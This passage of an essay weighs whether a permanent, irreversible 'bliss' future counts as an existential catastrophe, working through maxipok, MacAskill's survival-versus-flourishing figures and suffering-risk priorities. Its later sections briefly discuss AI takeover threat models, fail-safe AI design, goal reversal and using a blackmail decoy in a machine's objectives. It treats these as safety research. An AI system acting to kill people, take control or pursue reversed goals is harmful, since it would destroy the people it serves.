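Less extreme views can also dominate the average. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers the view that good futures stop getting much better once everyone is comfortable, while bad futures keep getting worse as they get bigger. With about 10^22 star systems within reach, the worst future on this view would be more than 10^22 times as bad as a comfortable utopia would be good. Even a tiny chance of that future would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. In *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, Rozendal (2019) similarly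 argues that when populations are large, theories that put no limit on value overwhelm the others.

Someone who gave such a theory even a little credence might find that it mattered more than their views on hedonism and pluralism. They might also find locked-in bliss very attractive. Once in place, the test cases contain no suffering and nobody can reverse them, so they would rule out the worst futures for good.

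### The genie's wish

Bostrom gives a different reason to worry about choosing while uncertain. He imagines a genie that grants humanity a wish, with dismally flawed results. Even a wish carried out perfectly can leave people worse off if they wished for the wrong thing. People who choose bliss might make this mistake, though they would never regret it.

He suggests that we may be deeply confused about what is valuable, and that preserving and improving our ability to recognise it therefore has great option value. Option value is the benefit of being able to decide later, when we know more.

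The earlier example can show how large this benefit might be. Suppose humanity waits until it learns which theory is true. If hedonism is true, people lock in bliss, worth 95. If pluralism is true, they build a varied civilization worth 80, a little short of the best future.

```
choose bliss now           0.4 × 95  +  0.6 ×  5   =   41
wait, learn, then choose   0.4 × 95  +  0.6 × 80   =   86
```

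Humanity might go extinct while it waits. Because 41 is about 48% of 86, waiting has the higher expected value as long as humanity has more than about a 48% chance of surviving to make the choice. A survival chance of about 35% would reduce the expected value of waiting to 30, as in the earlier example, and humanity would then do better to take the bliss.

These figures assume that people would learn the truth and act on it. Suppose there is only a 10% chance of that, and that otherwise they choose bliss. Waiting is then worth 45.5 if they survive, so it is worthwhile only if their chance of surviving is more than 90%.

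People might fail to learn in several ways. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a dictator who discovers what is morally valuable and doesn't care, or who makes sure never to hear an argument that might change his mind. A society on the verge of bliss could fail to learn without a dictator, because people who already spent their evenings in a mild version of that bliss might not want to fund research into whether it was a mistake.

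Rozendal considers whether option value gives people who are uncertain about morality a reason to prevent human extinction, and judges that value "neither clearly positive, nor big". The argument for postponing bliss may be stronger, because anyone who survives can still choose bliss later. But in both cases, the benefit depends on later generations choosing better than we would.

### Is irreversibility the main fault?

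For someone unsure whether pluralism is true, irreversibility may be the strongest objection to bliss. In the example, choosing now instead of waiting loses 45 points, entirely because pluralism might be true and people can't go back. If they could leave as soon as they learned it was true, the loss would be small.

Irreversibility matters much less to someone who is certain about what is valuable. A convinced hedonist thinks nothing is lost when people can no longer leave a life of bliss, and might prefer that they can't, so that nobody gives it up by mistake. A convinced pluralist objects to the bliss itself, and to its permanence only if people would otherwise have left.

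Irreversibility also can't explain why people object to bliss in particular, because locking in a pluralist's favourite civilization would be equally risky. A permanent ban on bliss would be a similar gamble, because hedonism might be true.

Uniform bliss differs from a varied civilization with an unchangeable constitution partly because it removes the ability to notice a mistake as well as the ability to correct one. The civilization might still have philosophers who thought the constitution was wrong, and their successors might find a way around it. Nobody in uniform bliss would look for a way out, and hedonium might not be capable of looking.

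The mergers fall in between. A merged mind couldn't bring back the people who formed it, but it could go on thinking about what was valuable. If it concluded that there ought to be other people, it might be able to create new ones. The willing merger is irreversible by stipulation, but it could still leave more options open than chosen bliss.

### Can a definition avoid taking sides?

Ord deliberately doesn't specify how the futures open to humanity determine its potential. The researcher Michael Aird, who also wrote *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, reads this as leaving some large questions open, such as whether a future containing only strange but in some sense "happy" digital minds would be an existential catastrophe, or whether failing to reach it would be. The answer depends on which moral theories we find credible and how we combine them. Ord's definition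 is therefore similar to the calculation above, but without values for the credences and scores.

Ord hopes humanity can fill them in later. He wants it to make itself safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that we can't tell whether humanity's potential is safe before we know what it is. They don't think keeping our options open avoids the problem, since presumably we only want to keep the morally valuable ones, and we need values to identify them.

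A machine that offers irreversible bliss shows the difficulty. If a society allows everyone to use it, people may lose every other option, but a permanent ban removes an option that some of them consider the best. A temporary ban leaves both choices to later generations, but it still favours some values over others, since people who want the bliss and die before the ban ends will never get it.

Cremer and Kemp also think that any definition based on lost value ties the study of existential risk to one group's values, although the field claims to speak for humanity. They point out that on Bostrom's account, a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without much technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would be. They doubt that many people would agree. They cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists,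 who judge actions by their consequences. Total utilitarians are only a fraction of that group.

An online reply to a critic of Ord and Bostrom points out that neither puts forward any version of utilitarianism and that both take moral uncertainty seriously. But part of Cremer and Kemp's complaint is that, in practice, Ord leaves "potential" undefined and then describes it largely in terms of advanced technology and expansion into space. A reader who values equality or virtue might define it quite differently.

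Arepo objects to the terminology for similar reasons, despite sharing more of Bostrom's values. Under this terminology, it would be an existential catastrophe if everyone adopted an ethical view that gave them no reason to fill the universe with people, and then lived happily on Earth until the Sun died. Arepo strongly favours views that do give such a reason, but thinks it is a mistake to build them into the vocabulary. It would be clearer to ask separately how much life the future will contain and how good that life will be. People could then agree that a future in which everyone chose to live happily on Earth would contain far less life than the galaxies could support, and argue only about how good that life would be.

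Arepo thinks that whether a future counts as a suffering catastrophe also depends on one's values. On a sufficiently negative view, a universe of happy people who occasionally felt melancholy about their ancestors would qualify. Neither this example nor Rozas's example of mild discomfort counts against the older definition, because it requires severe suffering.

One response to these complaints is to define existential catastrophe without evaluative terms. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have each suggested to Greaves that this might have advantages, but she isn't convinced. People with different values could then agree on which events were existential catastrophes, but they would disagree about how bad those events were. If the definition were evaluative, they could agree that existential catastrophes were terrible but would disagree about which events qualified. She doesn't think either definition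 is clearly better for discussion. Scientists who want to avoid value judgements can study particular scenarios in neutral terms, even if somebody chose those scenarios because they seemed terrible.

The four test cases describe outcomes without judging them. A hedonist and a pluralist could agree that chosen bliss had occurred, and that learning and friendship had ended, without agreeing that this was bad. But even a neutral description reflects somebody's values, because somebody has to decide what to include. For example, the table of test cases lists relationships and learning among the missing things, but not stamp collecting.

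Cremer and Kemp would separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethical questions of whether extinction is bad and what kinds of society are good. For the second question, they suggest that an easier first step might be to identify dystopias that are bad under most theories of value. Chosen bliss probably wouldn't make that list, because its value varies so sharply between theories. But Cremer and Kemp also want these judgements to be more democratic, and hardly anyone in Inglis's survey wanted a future of pure pleasure, so a public vote might well put bliss on the list.

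## What does the label change about priorities?

Even if the public voted to put bliss on a list of dystopias, people would still have to decide how much effort to spend on avoiding it. People who work on the long-term future must divide limited money and time between preventing extinction, preventing vast suffering and improving the futures in which humanity survives. Work on blissful futures could fall into any of these categories, depending on what people call those futures.

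### Pass or fail

Bostrom advises anyone trying to do good impartially to maximize the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. He calls this rule of thumb "maxipok". He reasons that the future could be so large that even a tiny reduction in the chance of losing it does more good than almost anything else. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes an earlier paper in which he said that risk-neutral utilitarians who care about total welfare should make this "priority number one, two, three and four".

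Maxipok sorts futures into two categories, existential catastrophes and everything else. Extinction and flawed realization both count as catastrophes because both lose most of what humanity could have had. If the best possible future is worth 100 points and a blissful one 5, extinction loses 100 points and the blissful future loses 95, so treating them alike is a fair approximation. But a universe full of agony falls into the same category, although it may be far worse than either.

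### What one percentage point is worth

Suppose a pluralist, who thinks a good future needs several kinds of good, values the best future at 100, irreversible bliss at 5, extinction at 0 and mass agony at −100. If a project moves one percentage point of probability from one of these outcomes to another, its benefit is a hundredth of the difference between their values.

| One point of probability moves from | Bliss worth 5 | Bliss entered at −100 by mistake | Bliss worth 95 |
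|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to bliss | +0.05 | −1.00 | +0.95 |
| Bliss to the best future | +0.95 | +2.00 | +0.05 |
| Agony to bliss | +1.05 | 0 | +1.95 |
| Agony to extinction | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |

The pluralist should care 19 times as much about turning bliss into the best future as about turning extinction into bliss. A hedonist who scores bliss at 95 should have the opposite priority, by the same ratio. Both gain most from replacing agony with bliss. Under Maxipok, that change has no value for the pluralist, because both agony and bliss count as failures.

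The middle column shows what happens when the pluralist calls bliss a suffering risk and gives it their usual score for suffering risks. Extinction then looks much better than bliss, and rescuing a universe from agony seems pointless if bliss is the result. These priorities change only because the pluralist has applied a label meant for futures full of suffering to a future without any. Their views about friendship, knowledge and pleasure are the same as before.

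People who prevent a deadly pandemic can't choose which future follows. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 60% chance of bliss and a 40% chance of the best future. Survival is then worth 43 to the pluralist and 97 to the hedonist. If bliss instead has a value of −100, survival is worth −20, and someone who has spent a career preventing extinction would have to conclude that the work did harm.

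Survival could be bad in expectation if enough of the surviving futures contained agony. If the chance of bliss stayed at 60%, the pluralist would reach that conclusion once the chance of agony rose above 21.5%, leaving less than 18.5% for the best future. Whether agony is that likely is a serious question, but a group can't consider it properly if it has already counted bliss as agony.

### Surviving and flourishing

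In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes "surviving", which means avoiding near-term catastrophes that would leave the future worth roughly nothing, from "flourishing", which means making the future more valuable if humanity does avoid them. "Better Futures", a 2025 series of essays by MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, is about flourishing.

His illustrative figures are an 80% chance of surviving and a surviving future only 10% as good as it could be. Eliminating the risk of not surviving would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

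The multiple is very sensitive to the figures. With a 99% chance of surviving and a future worth 1%, it rises to 9,801. It also compares the problems as if each could be solved completely, which nobody expects.

*Supplement* (MacAskill, 2026) gives a more exact version in which expected value is roughly the chance of surviving multiplied by the value of the future given survival. A future counts as not surviving only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. The pluralist's bliss is worth 5% of the best future, so in this model it counts as survival with very little flourishing. Maxipok would group the same bliss with extinction.

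The model assumes that surviving has positive expected value. In the example above, this holds only if bliss is entered at its proper value rather than at −100.

Rescued worlds may also be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a future worth 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with a future worth 1% and a 38% risk. If someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that their world is badly run. The future they have saved is then worth 1.9% on average, about a fifth of what they would have guessed beforehand. By analogy, a society that only just escapes extinction might be more tempted than others to settle for permanent bliss, though the experience might also make it more careful.

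People already have strong reasons to prevent their own deaths, so MacAskill expects flourishing to get much less attention than survival. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million. By that standard, Americans would pay more than a trillion dollars for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, doubts that the $10 million figure means much at this scale, because officials designed it for choosing between far smaller projects. Even so, voters seem unlikely to demand a comparable budget to ensure that a pleasant future is also varied.

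Neglect is a good reason to work on a problem only if the work can succeed, and MacAskill thinks this is the weakest part of the case for flourishing. A single company can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but agreements about how to govern distant stars may need most of the world's governments. People may also resist changes that go against their interests. Still, MacAskill argues that work on engineered pathogens and AI takeover once looked hopeless too, and that it is worth finding out whether a neglected problem can be solved.

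### Futures in between

Maxipok works best if nearly all futures are either very good or nearly worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption "Dichotomy" and illustrates what can go wrong without it. In its hypothetical example, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but would also lock in authoritarian control and make every future century 5% worse. If the free future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Under Maxipok, we should still choose the world government, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

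The paper separates an action's existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe, from its trajectory impact, which comes from changing the value of the future without a catastrophe. Here the existential impact is a gain of one point and the trajectory impact is a loss of five.

One defence of Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilization will keep improving until it is close to the best. Bostrom has suggested something like this. Uniform bliss is a clear exception, since nobody in it looks for improvements. A defender could reply that uniform bliss was never a reasonably good civilization and should count as a failure. That would satisfy the pluralist but not the hedonist, who would consider it a success.

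A related argument is that very rich people eventually run out of selfish things to buy, so most of the universe's resources would end up going towards doing good even if their wish to do good were faint. *Beyond Existential Risk* objects that some selfish desires have no natural limit, such as the desire to live for as long as possible. The desire for pleasure might be another, since someone who wanted as many years of bliss as possible could keep buying them until the stars burned out. People who did spend their wealth on moral goals, such as filling the galaxies with temples, might also be mistaken about what is good.

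A second defence is that value may have a ceiling that is fairly easy to reach. The paper describes a utopia of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people living in freedom and peace. Few people would give this up for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of extinction and a 0.1% chance of anything better, which suggests that this modest utopia already has much of the value they can imagine. But a future of chosen bliss would come near that ceiling only if value depended on happiness alone, since part of the utopia's appeal is that people are free to do different things.

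A third defence is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other. The paper calls this use "valorium", which for a classical hedonist is hedonium.

The evidence for such large differences comes mainly from people's reports of extreme experiences. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. Dostoevsky wrote that one might give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his epileptic seizures. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. Most people also wouldn't choose three days of the best possible experience, followed by ten years of nothing much, over ten years as good as the best moments of their lives. The paper concludes that we don't know. People today might be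 unable to imagine what a mind designed for pleasure could feel.

Even if hedonium were that good, different groups might control different stars. Suppose a future with hedonium at every star would be worth 95 to a hedonist and 5 to a pluralist, and one with a varied civilization at every star would be worth 60 to the hedonist and 100 to the pluralist. If half the stars went to each use and value adds up across stars, the future would be worth 77.5 to the hedonist and 52.5 to the pluralist. Switching one star from one use to the other would change both totals slightly, so many futures in between are possible.

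The label doesn't affect priorities if the effects of everything we do, other than preventing extinction, fade over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that machines could enforce a constitution forever by keeping copies of themselves and checking them against the original, and that star systems may be so easy to defend that whoever settles them first keeps them. Either mechanism could preserve a blissful future or a free one.

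The paper would replace maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", decisions that change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. If the future has an expected value of 30 points, the threshold is 0.03 points. Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to the pluralist's bliss gains 0.05 points, and moving it from bliss to the best future gains 0.95. Both changes meet the threshold, whether or not bliss counts as an existential catastrophe.

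### A week of voting

EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) asked people to vote on whether additional work should go towards reducing the chance of extinction or improving the futures in which we survive. It defined "extinction" as the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth. The result depended on this definition, which many voters may have missed. If machines killed every human and then built their own civilization, that would count as survival, so most AI safety work counted as improving the future. Riche pointed out that such work is normally called existential-risk reduction too.

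Estimates of the risk varied accordingly. At Tremlett's symposium, held the same week, Moorhouse thought extinction in this sense was much less than 1% likely this century, partly because machines would probably survive. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return at 1% to 5%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to AI development, thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would wipe out the biosphere on the present course, and doubted that the machines left behind would count as life or matter morally. Hedonium replacement would divide them similarly, because it kills everyone but leaves something that may feel wonderful, and the ballot question didn't make clear whether that was extinction.

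The philosopher Andreas Mogensen asked whether better institutions or values would last, since social changes often fade while extinction is permanent. MacAskill answered that he thought a permanent lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely. Their disagreement is relevant to how likely any of the four test cases is.

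Tyler John, a researcher and grantmaker, described attempts to change the long-term course of civilization as power grabs by people with particular values. He called this view cynical and oversimplified, but roughly his own. Preventing other people from choosing bliss is an obvious example. A ban looks like a rescue if bliss is a suffering risk, but more like one group outlawing another's way of life if bliss is something pluralists think wasteful.

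Some participants disliked the question itself. One objected on the EA Forum that few projects affect only one side of it, and that publicly debating whether to trade extinction against other losses would alienate potential allies. A voter in the *Discussion thread* thought the question gave little guidance about what to do.

### Replies in 2026

In a reply to *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of Forethought's critique, one reader objected that it made no sense to call maxipok false. The reader argued that a rule of thumb has to give better results than other rules people might follow, and that Bostrom never claimed maxipok was always right. The reader also suggested a weaker version of Dichotomy, on which most lock-ins that move us away from the best outcomes leave us with less than 10% of what we could otherwise have had. Bliss worth 5 fits this description, so it would be an existential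 catastrophe, and we would be right to follow maxipok and oppose it.

Another reader thought maxipok was easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in. This gives work on extinction a practical advantage. Hedonists and pluralists could both sign a treaty against engineered plagues, but everyone would have to agree about pleasure before signing one against permanent bliss.

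A third reader doubted that the future would contain vast numbers of lives worse than not existing, since people who preferred to die could presumably do so. This reader made an exception for suffering that someone creates deliberately as a threat. The argument is fairly reassuring about citizens, but much less so about workers that feel pain, simulated creatures and wild animals, which may have no way to end their lives.

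In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) said the essays had dramatically changed his mind about the best thing to do, though he worked for Forethought by then. Tremlett (2026) reopened the discussion in April with *Better Futures Highlight Week*.

### If suffering comes first

A group that aims only to reduce suffering might see a 2% chance of mass agony and a 20% chance of painless bliss. If it counts both as suffering risks, it will report a total risk of 22%, eleven times what it would report if it counted only agony, although the expected suffering is the same either way.

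The group could then spend its money badly. With bliss at −100, the highest-scoring project in the table, at 2.00, turns bliss into a varied future, which would prevent no suffering. The project that turns agony into bliss would score zero, even though it would do what the group exists to do.

The group may also damage its reputation. Outsiders who hear that it regards happiness as a suffering risk could reasonably wonder whether it objects to people enjoying themselves, and might stop listening before it discusses torture.

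### Planning for failure

In a 2016 essay on suffering-focused AI safety, Lukas Gloor proposed prioritizing "fail-safe" measures. People would identify the outcomes they least want and try to avoid them, rather than putting all their effort into one good outcome. Futures in which humanity loses control of AI could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain, and avoiding the worst of them might be much easier than getting everything right.

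If a machine is about to fail, most people would presumably prefer that it stop and leave them alive to try again, so bliss is a sensible alternative to killing them only when that isn't possible. Even then, an attempt to create bliss could miss and create agony, as in the near misses that DiGiovanni describes. With bliss worth 5 and agony −100, aiming for bliss is better than extinction only if the chance of such a miss is below about 4.8%. A hedonist who values bliss at 95 would accept a chance of up to about 49%, and someone who cares only about suffering wouldn't accept any.

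Yudkowsky's related rule is that AI designers should stay far from any design that could produce an outcome worse than death. Few goals lead to such outcomes, so a wide margin is feasible, and even a tiny probability of them is worth reducing. A wide margin isn't possible for ordinary existential catastrophes, because any machine powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it, just as a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to make 34 is close to one that gives −34. Designers can only try to prevent the errors that would turn the first kind of machine into the second.

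Permanent bliss seems to belong with the ordinary catastrophes. Many of the things people might want from a powerful machine, such as relieving depression or making life more enjoyable, are quite close to making everyone permanently blissful. A designer who treated bliss as worse than death would have to avoid all of these, and the rule of keeping far away from outcomes worse than death would no longer be practical. It makes more sense to keep far away from agony and guard against bliss with the usual precautions.

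Giving a machine a complete description of what people hate would be dangerous even if no error ever reversed its goals. Yudkowsky points out that the worst outcome under the machine's goals is also the most effective threat against it, so a blackmailer would know what to threaten. He would rather have an early system avoid side effects in general, except those its operators have approved, so that it never needs such a description.

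The mistaken score for bliss could serve as Yudkowsky's decoy only if the machine scored painless bliss as the worst thing in the world, below even agony. A machine working properly would then choose agony over bliss whenever it had to pick one. The benefit is that blackmailers would threaten the machine with universal happiness, and it would create bliss if its goals were reversed. Yudkowsky did consider using an event that would happen occasionally anyway, since a machine could recognize a meaningless decoy. But the decoy was also supposed to be something people didn't otherwise care about, and people care a great deal about whether the future is blissful.

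### Work that rival views can share

Sotala and Gloor argue that preventing suffering risks is in the common interest of many value systems. The last two rows of the table support this claim. Moving probability away from agony is an improvement by both the pluralist's and the hedonist's standards. A strict negative utilitarian, who scores every painless outcome at 0, gains 1.00 whether bliss or extinction replaces agony. Only the person who scored bliss at −100 has no reason to help prevent agony when the alternative is bliss.

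Work to prevent extinction is harder for all three views to support. A strict negative utilitarian gains nothing when people survive, and loses if some of the futures in which they survive contain agony. Suppose 5% of them do. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point then raises the probability of agony by 0.05 points, a loss of 0.05 on this person's scale. If the same programme also moved 0.1 points of probability from agony to bliss, the negative utilitarian would have a net gain of 0.05. The pluralist would gain about 0.1 from the addition and the hedonist about 0.2, so all three could support the combined programme.

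Sotala and Gloor think some AI safety work already reduces both the risk that AI will kill people and the risk that it will create suffering on a vast scale, because a machine that does what people want is less likely to do either. Other safeguards might work specifically against suffering. People who agree that torture is bad can support these safeguards even if they disagree about whether hedonium is good.

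Compromise can also mean accepting a smaller civilization. At Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill described a peaceful, happy civilization that never leaves the solar system. A strict utilitarian would trade it for a 10% chance of a civilization twenty times the size and a 90% chance of extinction, because the gamble has twice the expected value. MacAskill thought taking the gamble was problematic. Gloor said the modest future appealed to him because it gives existing people continuity, and many of them don't want anything that requires a galaxy. He didn't think other considerations should completely outweigh their interests. The same reasoning would give some weight to people who want to choose bliss for themselves, and to everyone who would rather be left out of it.

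### Are the numbers enough?

Perhaps none of these names matters once people have stated their values and probabilities. Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction, a 48% chance of bliss and a 32% chance of the best future, and that bliss is worth 5 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future is 100. In MacAskill's terms, the chance of surviving is 80% and the value of the future given survival is 43%. Raising the second figure to 100% would gain about five times as much as raising the first to 100%, so flourishing would look like a bigger problem than survival. Someone who counts bliss as an existential catastrophe would instead say that the risk of catastrophe is 68% and that preventing it is the whole problem. The two seem to disagree about priorities, but both would value a project that moves one percentage point of probability from bliss to the best future at 0.95.

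So the label makes no difference to someone who already has all the numbers and uses them consistently. The mistake in the table's middle column was a wrong number, and a pluralist who kept 5 in the calculation could call bliss a suffering risk, or anything else, without changing any decision. Much of the quarrel during the debate week was over labels in this sense.

But hardly anyone chooses a career or a charity by filling in such a table. People hear that something is a suffering risk, picture torture, and give it the priority torture deserves. Some rules also use the label in place of a number. Maxipok only requires deciding whether an outcome is an existential catastrophe, so how bliss is classified determines how much effort goes into preventing it.

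A number can also leave out information that other people need. A pluralist could give a 5 to a future of painless bliss or to one of enormous joy with nearly as much agony, and a strict negative utilitarian deciding whether to help would need to know which.
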